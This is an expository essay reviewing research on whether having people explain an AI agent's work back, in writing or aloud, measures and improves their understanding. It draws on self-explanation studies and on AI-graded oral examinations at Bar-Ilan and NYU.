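Teachers used explanation to help students learn long before AI could write code. *Self-explanation* means explaining material to oneself while studying in order to learn it. In 1989, the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues reported that students who learned more from worked physics examples also explained the examples to themselves more. But good students might simply explain more, so in a 1994 experiment Chi and colleagues asked some schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a text about the circulation of blood, while others read the text twice. The children who explained learned more than those who reread, though explaining also takes longer.

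*Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 results from 64 reports on prompting people to explain what they were studying. On average, people who were prompted did 0.55 standard deviations better than those who weren't, a medium effect. Bisra and colleagues think explaining helps people notice and fill in missing information, and revise earlier beliefs that conflict with what they are learning, according to a passage quoted in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

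The Explanation Gate seems to have done better than this average. Suppose people can repair a program once their understanding passes a certain level, and understanding follows a bell curve. Without the gate, 23% succeeded. A gain of 0.55 standard deviations would raise this to about 43%, or 11 of 26 people. In the experiment, 16 of the 26 succeeded, which would take a gain of about one standard deviation. The smaller gain falls inside the experiment's wide interval, so the gate's true effect may be about average and the rest may be luck. It's also possible that the questions about state updates gave the gated group extra help with that particular fault.

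The type of prompt seems to matter. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) tabulates Bisra and colleagues' results, with an effect of 0.68 for prompts to explain something and 0.42 for prompts to justify it. Prompts about people's own thinking had an effect of only 0.19, though just three studies used them. Explaining helped more when people were studying a text (0.79) than when they were solving problems (0.48). Reading an agent's work is more like studying a text, which is mildly encouraging. But these figures come from different studies with different students and subjects, so the wording of the prompts may not have caused the differences between them.

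#### When everyone gets the same amount of time

Many of these gains could come from the extra time that explaining takes. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies in which the advantage of self-explanation disappeared when the other group spent the same total time practising more problems. Neither study gave people feedback on their explanations, so Chen and colleagues tested whether explaining would do better with AI feedback.

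In one study, 92 adults had 60 minutes to practise calculus. One group only solved problems. A second group also chose an explanation from a menu after each problem, and a third wrote its own explanation instead of choosing one. A language model marked each written explanation as wrong, partly right or right, and supplied a correct one after two failed attempts. The group that wrote explanations got through far fewer problems, yet all three groups did about equally well on the final test.

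Writing explanations did help with one kind of question on the final test, where information needed for the answer was missing and participants had to notice and explain this. On these questions, people who had practised writing explanations scored about 12 percentage points higher for their explanations than people who had only solved problems (p = 0.030), but they didn't choose the right answer significantly more often. They may have understood the problems better, or they may have learned to write explanations that get high marks.

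Chen and colleagues' result is encouraging for supervisors, who face a similar problem when they have to notice what an agent's summary leaves out. But it also suggests that explain-backs could overstate understanding, because practice might improve a supervisor's explanations more than her ability to use the work.

This comparison differs somewhat from the one a supervisor faces, however. The other calculus students spent their time solving problems, which is an excellent way to learn calculus. A supervisor who doesn't have to explain the payment step will probably approve it and do something else, rather than spend ten minutes practising with it. So an explain-back could be very useful even if it works no better than other kinds of study, provided it gets people to study the work at all.

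#### Remembering and teaching

Explaining something without looking at it also requires people to recall it, and recalling what one has learned, known as *retrieval practice*, helps people remember it later. In 2018, the psychologists Koh, Lee and Lim separated the effect of recalling from the effect of explaining. After studying, some participants taught the material without notes, some taught it with notes, some only practised recalling it, and some did arithmetic. A week later, those who had taught without notes and those who had only practised recalling did better on a comprehension test than the other two groups.

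Sankaranarayanan based the Explanation Gate partly on software that students learn from by teaching it. If Koh, Lee and Lim are right, much of the benefit of teaching comes from having to recall the material. This is another reason for a supervisor to close the agent's summary before she explains the work. It also suggests that when an explain-back is meant to help her learn, she should try to answer from memory before she opens the files, even if the judge lets her check them afterwards.

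But people can only recall what they once knew, and the head of the software team couldn't have learned from the agent's paragraph why the program keeps its own list of charges. Self-explanation seems better than recall for noticing a gap like that, at least if the judge asks about the reason or she thinks to ask herself.

The supervisor will also need to remember the answer. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) combined studies in mathematics and found small to moderate gains on tests taken straight after explaining, but much less evidence that the gains last. Sankaranarayanan's participants began their repairs within minutes of finishing their programs, too soon to have forgotten much. Research on retrieval practice suggests that asking a supervisor to explain the work again from memory after a week or so would help her remember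 it. This would take only a few minutes and would also show the judge what she had forgotten.

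## How well does a scored explanation measure understanding?

A judge scores a supervisor's explanation to measure how well the supervisor understands the work, but the score might instead depend on how well she writes, how much she says or who the judge is. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, list four ways researchers measure how well people understand code: asking them to describe it, suggest better names for its parts, rate their own confidence, or edit it, for instance by repairing a fault. Descriptions are quick to collect, but someone who describes code well may not be able to repair it.

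### What a valid score has to do

A score is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For an explain-back, there are four things to check.

Different judges should give the same explanation similar scores. If one colleague gives the head of the shop's software team 80 out of 100 for her explanation of the payment step and another gives the same explanation 50, the score depends heavily on who grades it.

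The score should also be separate from the quality of the agent's work. An agent can write an excellent payment step for someone who doesn't understand any of it, and a judge who admires the code may score a vague explanation too generously.

The score should correlate at least loosely with other signs of competence. People who know more about programming will usually understand a given change better, so a score unrelated to their knowledge might just be noise.

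Finally, the score should predict how people do on a performance test, such as finding a fault in the work they explained. A score can pass the other three checks and still be useless. Suppose every judge ignores the explanation and writes down the supervisor's average university grade. The judges would agree, the quality of the agent's code wouldn't affect the score, and the score would correlate with other signs of competence. But it would contain no information about whether she understands the payment step.

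### Explaining code in plain English

Computing teachers have been scoring students' plain-English explanations of short pieces of code for years.

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) asked students about their own programs just after they handed them in. The students were adults taking an online programming course in Finland in autumn 2020, before AI coding assistants were common. In one exercise, they wrote a countdown for three rockets using two loops, which are instructions that repeat. The outer loop went through the rockets one at a time, and the inner loop counted down from 5 to 0 for each. The students then described the job of each loop in a few words.

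Of the 65 students whose countdowns passed all the automated tests, 15 gave a wrong or irrelevant description of the inner loop. A common mistake was to say that it printed "Lift off!", which the program prints after the inner loop has finished. Slightly less than a third of the students failed at least one of the two questions, compared with about a third in an earlier exercise with three questions. So a working program was weak evidence of understanding even when students had written it themselves.

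A later study, *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023), found a similar result using questions that a computer generated from each student's code. The questions were deliberately simple, yet 27% of the engineering students with passing programs got at least one wrong. Students who struggled with questions about their program's logic also tended to finish the course with fewer points.

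These scores do fairly well on the first three checks. In the 2021 study, a second researcher reclassified 18% of the answers and agreed with the first on 86% of them. Many students handed in good programs but explained them badly, so the scores weren't just another measure of the program. Correct answers also correlated more strongly with later success in the course than correct programs did. However, students who had taken programming courses before also answered better (r = 0.43), and their experience may have helped them with the rest of the course too.

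The evidence on performance is less direct. *Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) cites earlier research in which students who were good at understanding code were also good at writing it and at working out by hand what it would do. But that research was about programming skill in general, and a good programmer can still misunderstand a particular change made by an agent.

### Can a program mark the explanation?

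Smith and Zilles tested how well a language model could mark explanations of code. The model wrote new code from each explanation, and that code was then tested. They applied the method to 6,380 answers that course staff had already marked, from 42 exam questions. The staff accepted an answer only if it was correct and unambiguous and described the code's overall purpose.

The method agreed with the staff moderately well (Cohen's kappa was 0.58). When they disagreed, the method had usually accepted an answer that the staff rejected. One question showed a function that calculates an average. The staff rejected a student's answer that it returns the sum of the elements divided by the length of the list, because the answer never mentions an average. The method accepted the answer because GPT-4, the model in this study, could easily write working code from it.

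This leniency is less of a problem for an explain-back, where a step-by-step account is more useful than a statement of purpose.

A more serious risk is that the model correctly fills in what the explanation leaves out. Suppose the head of the software team writes only that the program "uses a list of recent charges to stop duplicates". She hasn't said whether the program checks the list before or after charging the customer, but a capable model would probably choose the right order anyway. The new code would pass the tests, and she would get credit for a detail the model supplied. Smith and Zilles told GPT-4 to write code like a beginner, but they did this to make the code readable for students, not to stop the model from filling gaps.

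Simpler marking programs have a different weakness, which is that they can ignore word order. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes one that did about as well as typical human graders by looking only at which words an answer contained. Such a program can't distinguish "it checks the list, then charges the customer" from "it charges the customer, then checks the list". Since it still did well, answers with the right words must usually be correct, at least when they are short and students aren't trying to fool the program. But a supervisor can copy the right words from the agent's summary without understanding the work.

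### The Bar-Ilan examination

*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that made scored explanations part of the grade in spring 2026. The course's 247 students wrote up to three programs, with AI if they liked, and an AI system then examined them on their own code. Most students sat two of these examinations, and there were 546 sittings in total, including retakes and interrupted attempts.

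Each student sat at a locked-down computer in a room with cameras but no supervisor, and had 16 minutes to answer three questions. Sarne and colleagues call this an oral examination, although students typed their answers. The questions referred to particular lines of the student's program and became harder or easier depending on the previous answer. (An automated voice examination at New York University took its questions from a description of the project instead.)

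One language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did three jobs. As examiner, it read the code, asked the questions and gave each answer a provisional score from 1 to 5. As grader, it scored the answers from the transcript, without direct access to the code, and produced an "oral score" out of 100. As code reviewer, it scored the program without seeing the transcript. Keeping the jobs separate was meant to stop tidy code from raising the oral score and fluent answers from raising the code score. The oral score made up three quarters of the final grade.

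The scale works well for scoring people's explanations of an agent's code. An answer scores 5 if it says what the code does and why, in terms specific to that code, 3 if it says only what the code does, and 1 if it contradicts the code. Forgetting a variable's name lowers the score by at most one point.

#### What the scores went along with

Sarne and colleagues wrote down five criteria with numerical thresholds before they extracted any data. The main analysis used the third exercise, in which every student was supposed to take the AI examination. The oral score had almost no correlation with the quality of the same student's code (−0.073, 95% interval −0.205 to 0.063), but it had a correlation of 0.419 (0.294 to 0.523) with the student's average grade across the degree. The table gives the correlation of each kind of score with that average grade.

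| Score | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (oral score) | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.419 |
| Code quality | 0.068 | −0.004 | 0.045 |
| Automated tests | −0.014 | 0.081 | No tests |

Nearly all the students did well on the automated tests, so their test scores couldn't have distinguished between them. In the second exercise, 99.4% of the students who took the oral examination scored at least 90 out of 100 on the tests, while their oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. The high test scores also explain the one criterion that the study failed to meet. Sarne and colleagues had predicted that students who expected the tests to decide their grade would do better on them than students who expected the oral examination to decide it, but the median test score was 100 in both groups.

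The explanation score's near-zero correlation with code quality is informative because the score also correlated with students' grades, whereas random numbers would have been unrelated to both. The near-zero correlation is still a little surprising, since one would normally expect people who understand their code better to write better code. Help from AI may have weakened that connection, but the study didn't test this.

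#### How consistent the scores were

To see whether the grader was consistent, Sarne and colleagues had it score 50 transcripts five more times each. The agreement between these scores was 0.978, where 1 is perfect, and the five scores for a transcript typically differed by one point.

But a model can agree with itself and be wrong. The code reviewer was even more consistent, at 0.999, yet in 148 of its 216 reviews of the third exercise it took points off for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. Nobody would have discovered this by running it again. (The university gave the points back, and the correlation between the oral score and the corrected code score was 0.002.)

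The scores were much less consistent when the same student sat two oral examinations on different programs, with a correlation of 0.313. A student who scored 13 points above average in the second exercise could expect to score only about 3 points above average in the third. Human examiners may be no more consistent. Sarne and colleagues cite another course in which staff gave each student two five-minute oral examinations, and the scores correlated at 0.34.

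Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences in understanding, because a student can understand one program well and another badly. The rest would come from luck with the questions, tiredness, or other chance factors on the day. Retakes on the same program suggest that luck could be important, as the median student's score rose by 11 points from the first attempt to the last. However, these students had often asked for a retake because they were unhappy with their grade, so their scores were likely to rise even if they had learned nothing in between.

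#### Five appeals and no human examiner

Students could appeal their grades, and teaching assistants decided the appeals by reading the transcript and the code. Of the 23 appeals, five disputed the oral score, and the assistants upheld all five.

Five of the 461 graded results were corrected, about 1%, but this doesn't show how often a person would have disagreed with the grader overall, because there were only five cases and the students chose them. Students rarely appeal a grade that is too high, and some who deserved more probably didn't appeal either. It's also slightly worrying that the assistants sided with the student every time they reconsidered an oral score.

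Checking the scores would take a comparison with human examiners, which the study doesn't have. Teaching assistants read samples of the answers and scores and found them sound, but they had no marking scheme, and the study didn't measure how far they agreed with each other. Sarne and colleagues call this the clearest limitation of their study and plan to have human examiners score a sample of the transcripts independently. The examination has therefore not really passed the first check, for consistency, because only the model's consistency has been measured.

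The model was cheap, though, at no more than $1.37 per sitting on average. A human examiner would have spent about 146 hours just asking the questions.

### Why a link with grades says little about one piece of work

A student's average grade reflects years of work in many subjects. Students with high averages tend to know more, study harder and write better under time pressure, and each of these could raise the oral score whatever program the questions were about. The correlation of 0.419 is also modest, since it means average grades can account for about 18% of the differences in how students ranked in the examination.

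The way answers were marked made the scores more likely to be linked to general knowledge. In one session, the examiner asked about a function that the operating system calls when it interrupts the program. The student had left the function empty and printed the program's messages elsewhere, and explained that this made it possible to track the interruptions. The examiner gave this answer 3 out of 5. It accepted the practical reasons but expected the textbook one, that printing inside such a function isn't safe. The student may have described their own reason perfectly and lost points for not knowing something about operating systems in general.

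That is a fair way to mark an operating systems course, but an explain-back tests whether the supervisor can give the agent's reason for a particular decision. A better reason from a textbook might not be the one the agent acted on.

Longer answers also earned higher oral scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44. Students who gave longer answers may have understood more, or the grader may have given higher scores for length itself. When Sarne and colleagues adjusted for length, the correlation between oral scores and average grades in the third exercise fell from 0.415 to 0.349, so length explains some but not most of the link. In the first exercise, which had fewer students, the adjusted correlation was no longer clearly different from zero.

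Some individual cases suggest that the oral score captured at least part of students' understanding of their own programs. One student, whose code looked strongly machine-generated, explained it step by step and scored 92. Another, who scored 69, couldn't explain a command that ends a loop and claimed that the loop kept running. Averaging several answers can hide a specific gap like this, though. Someone who saw only the 69 might have guessed that the student was a little weak on everything.

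Sarne and colleagues propose examining students twice on the same program, with new questions the second time, to find out how much the score depends on the particular program. If the two scores agreed much more closely than the 0.313 for different programs, the score would depend partly on the program. A better test would be to plant a fault in each student's program afterwards and see whether those with high oral scores were more likely to repair it. Sankaranarayanan set a repair of this kind after his Explanation Gate, and 10 of the 26 people whose explanations had passed couldn't do it.

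The shop presumably already knows that the head of its software team is a good programmer. The explain-back is meant to show whether she understood this week's change. Suppose she skimmed the change while a junior colleague studied it for an hour. If the score mostly reflected general ability, she would score higher than he would, and the shop might call the wrong person when payments stop working.

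### Counting what supervisors say

The Bar-Ilan students explained code they had handed in as their own. Two other studies are closer to an explain-back, because their participants described what an agent had done for them.

In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues had 16 people complete two spreadsheet tasks, such as working out prices with a formula that looks up values in another sheet. Participants did one task with an ordinary agent, which made all its changes and then summarised them. They did the other with PISTA, which stopped at each step, showed the formula it had used and explained what it had done and why. Participants could question or change a step before PISTA continued.

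After each task, Sabouri and colleagues asked people to "explain what the agent did and why." They divided each explanation into segments and counted those that mentioned a step or its outcome, a reason something happened, a formula, a specific column or value, or a mistake the agent had made. Explanations averaged 4.38 such segments after people used PISTA and 2.94 after they used the ordinary agent (p = 0.015). The researchers treat this count as a measure of how deeply people understood the work.

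People completed about the same share of the subtasks with both agents, 53% with PISTA and 50% with the other, and nobody had to repair a formula or predict a result without the agent. The study therefore can't connect the richer explanations to anything people could do better. The explanations weren't necessarily worthless, because the two agents were equally capable and someone can finish a subtask with an agent's help without understanding it.

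People said more when explaining PISTA's work, but they may not have understood more. Naturally talkative people can't explain the difference, because everyone used both agents and they would have raised both averages. However, people using PISTA had just read an explanation of every step, including the names of the formulas, and could have added segments by repeating it. The ordinary agent gave them only a summary to repeat.

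A count can also give a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. The sales manager first said that the agent used email addresses to find 60 duplicates in his customer list and removed them, leaving 940 customers who spent $470,000. A researcher could count four segments in this account (a step, a column, an outcome and a value). If the manager had said "It deleted people who only share an office address, so the total is too low", he might have got two or three, even though this answer shows that he understood the problem and the first one repeats the agent's mistake. None of the five categories is for false statements.

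More segments can even be a sign of a weaker explanation. Smith and colleagues also divided explanations of code into segments, but to classify how well students understood the code. A student who recognises that a function calculates an average can say so in one segment, while one who doesn't may need three to say that it adds up the numbers, counts them and divides.

A judge can avoid most of these problems by listing the points that matter before she hears the explanation, and scoring only those. For the customer list, these points might be the rule for matching customers, what the rule assumes, and how the total changes if that assumption is wrong. The manager would then get no points for describing columns and values, even at length.

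### Naming the steps and missing the mistake

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, scored explanations against a list of this kind. Twenty regular users of AI agents watched recordings of an agent's work, presented as if live. The tasks included screening job applicants and sorting customer reviews. In some sessions, people saw only the chat with the agent, its progress and its results. In others, they could also open a diagram of the steps it had taken. Afterwards, they judged whether the agent had completed the task successfully, and they described its main steps and tools.

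The researchers compared each description with a list of what the agent had really done. They calculated two figures, *recall* and *precision*:

recall = correct steps named ÷ all the steps the agent took

precision = correct steps named ÷ all the steps the person named

Suppose an agent took five steps, and someone names four of them along with one that never happened. Their recall and precision are both 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. If they keep talking and guessing, their recall may improve but their precision will fall, so this method can detect talkativeness, which counting segments can't.

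| What people did | Chat only | Chat and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Steps named (recall) | 78% | 94% |
| Named steps that were correct (precision) | 95% | 98% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Sessions in which they judged the result correctly | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Precision was high in both conditions, so people weren't inventing steps to seem knowledgeable. But Wu and colleagues don't say whether people could still see the diagram while describing the steps. If they could, some of the extra recall may have come from reading the steps off the screen, as a supervisor could with the agent's summary open.

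The last row of the table is closest to a performance test, because people had to use what they had understood to decide whether the work was right. With the diagram, people named nearly every step but still misjudged the result in 8 of 23 sessions. Even the 65% they judged correctly may slightly overstate their understanding. The agent had always got something wrong, either through its own mistake or because its instructions were faulty, so anyone who distrusted every result would have been right every time. It would have been useful to include a few tasks that the agent had done properly.

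In the customer review task, someone could name every step the agent took and still miss its mistake. The agent was supposed to read the reviews already in a spreadsheet, leave those out, classify the new ones as positive or negative, and add them. It read the old reviews but then ignored them and added everything. Nobody with only the chat found this mistake in five sessions, and people with the diagram found it in two of six. A judge would be more likely to expose this gap in understanding by asking "How did the agent decide which reviews were new?" than by asking for a list of steps.

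In another task, the agent accepted a job applicant whose CV gave a fictional location, because it took the place to be in Europe. The diagram helped little, with three of six people judging the result correctly when they had it and two of six when they didn't. To spot the mistake, people had to question a detail in the CV itself, and someone could explain the agent's steps perfectly without doing that.

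Overall, people named more steps and judged more results correctly when they had the diagram. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the people who named more steps were the ones who judged correctly. The diagram might have improved both separately, for example by making a missing step easy to see. Wu and colleagues collected a description and a judgement in every session, so they could check directly whether people who explained the agent's work well were also more likely to notice when it was wrong, though with 46 sessions the answer would be rough.

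## Does speaking reveal gaps that writing hides?

The head of the shop's software team could explain the payment step in a typed paragraph or in a conversation with a colleague. The conversation seems more likely to expose what she doesn't know, but that may not be because she is speaking.

Three claims are easy to confuse. Explaining the agent's work, aloud or in writing, may show more about a person's understanding than reading an explanation does. A live exchange may show more than a single answer, because the judge can ask about whatever the person left out. And speech may show more than typing, which is the only one of the three claims about speaking itself.

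If a team replaced typed paragraphs with spoken conversations and found more gaps in understanding, it wouldn't know whether the speaking or the follow-up questions had made the difference. Either can be used without the other. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) mentions a course in which 600 students recorded their answers on video, without the back-and-forth of an ordinary oral examination. At Bar-Ilan, students typed all their answers, but each question still depended on the answer before it.

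### What a judge might gain from speech

Someone typing an explanation can delete a wrong first attempt. Suppose the supervisor writes that the program checks earlier charges with the payment company. She then has doubts, looks at the code and corrects the sentence, so the judge sees only the corrected version. If she had been speaking, the judge would have heard the mistake and known what she believed when she approved the change. A strict time limit on typing would have a similar effect, though, because she would have less time to look things up.

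Someone who has to answer aloud also can't paste in the agent's summary, but she could still read it out. Students took the New York University examination at home, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that a second AI system could have fed them answers through a headset. If a student repeated those answers naturally, neither the transcript nor the video would show it. Bar-Ilan's locked-down computers probably prevented more copying than having students speak at home would have.

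A spoken follow-up question gives the supervisor no time to prepare. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a rehearsed answer breaks down within one or two follow-ups if the student doesn't understand it. This is plausible, and it's a reason to ask follow-up questions, but they don't need to be spoken. A judge can send them almost as quickly in a chat window.

Typing can't easily reproduce the sound of someone hesitating. If the supervisor says, "It checks the list, um, after it charges the customer?" the judge can hear that she isn't sure about the order. If she types the same sentence without the "um" and the question mark, it looks like a confident mistake.

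### Can listeners hear what someone knows?

In a 1993 study using general knowledge questions, Smith and Clark found that people who are unsure of an answer may pause for longer, say "um", let their pitch rise or add phrases such as "I guess" (described in Krahmer and Swerts, 2005, *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*). Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated that study and also found that listeners could use these cues to estimate reasonably well how certain a speaker was.

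Krahmer and Swerts filmed 20 adults answering 40 questions, such as "What is the capital of Switzerland?" To measure certainty separately from how the adults sounded, they then repeated the questions and asked the adults to rate how sure they were that they would recognise each correct answer in a multiple-choice test, which they took afterwards. When the adults were unsure, they were more likely to hesitate, say "um", raise their pitch, move their eyebrows or pull a face. People who watched the recordings judged the adults' uncertainty more accurately than that of seven- and eight-year-olds, who gave fewer clear signs. An earlier study by Swerts and Krahmer found that people judge uncertainty more accurately when they can see the speaker as well as hear them, so a judge may learn more from a video call than from a phone call.

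But these questions had one-word answers. Explaining the payment step takes several sentences, and a supervisor may pause just to decide what to say next.

A bigger problem is that hesitation shows how sure people feel, not whether they are right. A judge who relied on it would doubt a supervisor whose explanation was halting but correct and pass one whose explanation was fluent but wrong. The illusion of explanatory depth makes the second mistake more likely, because people who overrate their understanding have less reason to hesitate.

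Listeners also judge people who hesitate as less knowledgeable, even though those people may know just as much. In *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues (2025) showed participants videos of people giving directions, and participants rated fluent speakers as more knowledgeable than hesitant ones. The researchers then repeated the study with an actress, keeping her word choice and intonation the same, and participants again gave her lower ratings when she hesitated. Gestures made no significant difference in either study.

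*The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* reports experiments in which hesitation affected whether listeners judged sentences to be true, possibly because they were guessing how certain the speaker was. Rising intonation had a similar effect, even when the speaker didn't stumble. So a judge might reject a correct explanation because the supervisor's voice went up at the end.

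Yilmaz describes earlier research that found people say "uh" and "um" less often when they can see their listener. So the same supervisor might sound less knowledgeable on the phone than in the judge's office.

A judge can still treat a pause as a reason to ask a question. If the supervisor hesitates over the order of the steps, the judge can ask what the program does when the second request arrives, and score only the answer.

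### Do people learn more by explaining aloud?

Most experiments that compare speech with writing test whether people who explain something aloud understand it better afterwards, not whether a judge finds more gaps in spoken explanations. But the participants usually explain the material to an imaginary person, so the experiments do separate speaking from answering follow-up questions.

*Gaining from explaining* (2016) reports one of these experiments. Some participants studied a text for a test and then studied it again. Others studied it expecting to explain it, and then did so in writing or on video. Those who explained on video learned more than those who studied the text again, while those who explained in writing did not. The difference may have come from the camera rather than from speaking, because people may try harder when they know that others might watch them. The gap between video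 and writing could also be due to chance, even though only video beat restudying.

*Learning by explaining orally or in written form?* (Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter, 2020) found that the benefit of speaking depended on how difficult the material was. In the study, 115 students read one text in complex language and one in simple language, then either explained the content to an imaginary fellow student, aloud or in writing, or just recalled it.

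For the complex text, students who explained it aloud understood more afterwards than those who explained it in writing, and those who only recalled the content did worst. For the simple text, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers linked the advantage of speaking to how comprehensive the explanations were and how many personal references they contained. They think speaking makes people feel more as though someone is listening.

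If the same holds for an agent's work, a supervisor might benefit from talking through a complicated change, while a typed explanation would be enough for a simple one. However, the text was difficult because of its language, and an agent can describe a complicated change in very simple sentences. Nobody knows whether speaking would help as much in that case.

The preprint *Explaining Out Loud* reports a larger experiment with 156 German secondary school students, aged 17 or 18 on average. They watched a 25-minute lecture on cognitive load theory, which is about how much information people can handle while learning. Some then explained the material to an imaginary student, aloud or in writing and with or without prompts, while others studied it again. Students who had explained it aloud understood it better than those who had explained it in writing, both one day and seven days later. Prompts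 made no significant difference.

The researchers rated the explanations for signs of productive thinking and found more in the spoken ones. They suggest that speaking makes it easier for students of this age to produce long, thoughtful explanations. That would make sense, since most people talk faster than they write. A supervisor who types quickly or has no time limit might gain less from speaking.

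These results favour speech, but Jacob and colleagues say that comparisons between speaking and writing have been inconsistent. Differences in difficulty may be one reason, and small experiments another. In *Providing Written or Oral Explanations?* (2017), for example, 48 students explained how combustion engines work, either aloud or in writing. With 24 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, but would usually miss a moderate one.

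If speaking helps people learn, that could make it a worse test of understanding, because a supervisor who works out the answer while she talks may seem to have understood the change all along.

### The New York University voice examination

Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe an oral exam with follow-up questions. Students in a course on managing AI products at New York University's business school handed in well-written analyses of their projects, but many couldn't talk through a single decision from their own work when their teachers questioned them in class. The researchers write that this gap was "too consistent to be nerves."

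They may be right, but they report a classroom observation and don't say how many students struggled. The observation also doesn't show that speaking exposed the gap, because the students had to answer unexpected questions without the time or help they'd had when writing the analyses. They might have struggled just as much in a typed conversation.

The researchers then replaced the final examination with a conversation with an AI voice agent. The agent first asked about the student's project, then about a real company's use of AI that the course had covered. For the project, it might ask how the student would measure success, and then what might get worse if the company pursued that measure too hard. It was instructed to respond to vague answers by demanding specifics, with prompts such as "Give me a number. What's your assumption?"

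The agent had only a summary of each project and couldn't open the student's slides or code, so it could test whether an answer was coherent but not whether it matched the work. A judge who has only an agent's summary has the same problem.

Three language models (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5) scored the transcript from 0 to 4 on each of five aspects. Then each model read the other two models' scores and reasons, and could revise its own. Finally, Claude combined the results into a grade.

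| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 min | 30 min |
| All three models gave the same score, before consultation | 29% | 49% |
| All three models gave the same score, after consultation | 74% | 86% |
| Scores at least 2 points apart, before and after | 11%, then 1% | 1%, then 0% |
| Agent's questioning turns with several questions at once | 31% | 11% |
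| Students who found it more stressful than a written examination | 83% | 63% |
| Students who said it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |

(The last two rows come from voluntary surveys, which 30 students answered in autumn and 32 in spring.)

#### What the agreement means

In autumn, before the models consulted each other, Gemini gave students an average of 16.3 out of 20 and Claude gave 13.0. Consultation reduced this gap to about one point. The scores may have converged because the models exchanged good reasons, or because both moved towards a shared mistake. Ipeirotis and Rizakos favour the first explanation, because the models cited particular passages when they changed their scores, but say they can't rule out the second.

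High agreement doesn't make the grades correct. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 autumn examinations, and the instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's, which were the most generous. After reading the evidence that the stricter models had cited, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. Those models may have identified real weaknesses, but this wasn't an independent check, because the instructor had seen their arguments. The researchers say that an independent check would require experts to grade a sample without seeing the models' scores.

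Talking for longer didn't seem to help students. The student with the shortest autumn examination, 9 minutes, got the highest score, 19 out of 20, while the student with the longest, 41 minutes, got 12. But at Bar-Ilan, longer typed answers tended to score higher. The two measures of length aren't quite comparable, because the length of a conversation includes pauses and the agent's questions.

#### Cost

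The examination was cheap to run. Grading cost about $0.29 per student in autumn and an estimated $0.96 in spring, when a more expensive model produced the final grades. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice agent. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute examination would cost about $3.40 in total for a course that had used up its subscription. They put the cost of two human graders at about $750 for 36 students, or roughly $21 per student.

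Writing the questions and the marking scheme took another four to eight hours. A course can spread that work over many students, but a judge who asks one supervisor about one change can't.

#### What went wrong

In autumn, the agent often asked several questions at once. One student complained that it asked three or four at a time even after requests to slow down. Students who answered two of four questions might have forgotten the others rather than not known the answers, so the researchers told the grading models not to deduct points for the missing parts. Instructions to the agent didn't solve the problem. In spring, a separate program checked each turn and asked the agent to rewrite any that contained more than one question, which helped considerably.

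When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it often rephrased the question and accidentally changed its meaning. It also treated silence as a sign of a lost connection. After five seconds it would ask, "Are you there?", often while a student was thinking. The researchers raised the limit to 15 seconds in spring, but the interruptions continued, and they now plan to use 30. Interruptions like these would also keep a judge from learning anything from a supervisor's pauses.

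The agent was also supposed to choose one of eight company cases at random, but it chose the same one in 6 of the first 7 examinations. Students could have warned each other about that case. In spring, ordinary code chose the case, and none came up in more than 22% of examinations.

The researchers gave the agent a copy of a professor's voice from a conference speech. They expected students to find it familiar, but students called it aggressive and condescending, and one wrote, "Make it less mean." Switching to a calmer voice ended these complaints.

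#### Did speaking measure understanding better?

Most students agreed that the examination had tested their actual understanding, but more students said it measured their understanding worse than a written examination would than said it did so better. In autumn, 15 of 30 said worse and 6 said better. In spring, 13 of 32 said worse and 7 said better. Students may be poor judges of this, and the technical problems probably lowered their ratings of the agent. Still, their answers don't support the idea that speaking reveals more than writing.

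### Why Bar-Ilan used typing

Sarne and colleagues give two reasons for having students type their answers. Typing lets students organise and revise an explanation of their code before sending it. It also avoids transcription errors in technical terms and in the names programmers give to parts of their code.

Transcription errors matter if a language model scores the spoken answers. A speech recogniser could easily turn a function's name into two ordinary words, which the model might misread as the supervisor describing a function that doesn't exist. A colleague listening with the code open would probably know what she meant.

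Having time to revise helps a supervisor explain the payment step fully, but it can hide what she understood when she approved the change. If she types her explanation, the judge could ask for a quick first answer and then let her improve it.

#### Anxiety

More students found the New York examination stressful in autumn than in spring, which suggests the agent's faults caused some of the stress, although other things may also have changed. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the stress, since all nine survey respondents who had taken an oral examination before found this one more stressful than a written one. In both terms, slightly more than half of the respondents said they would prefer a written examination in future.

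But speaking isn't always more stressful. Some students who receive special arrangements because of anxiety told Ipeirotis and Rizakos that the agent was less stressful than a typical examination. In *Enhancing example-based learning*, Hoogerheide, Renkl and colleagues (2019) found that students who taught a worked example on video were more aroused than students who only studied it, but no more worried. The students who taught also solved later problems better. Explaining work back to a friendly colleague when little is at stake may be more like teaching on video than taking a final examination.

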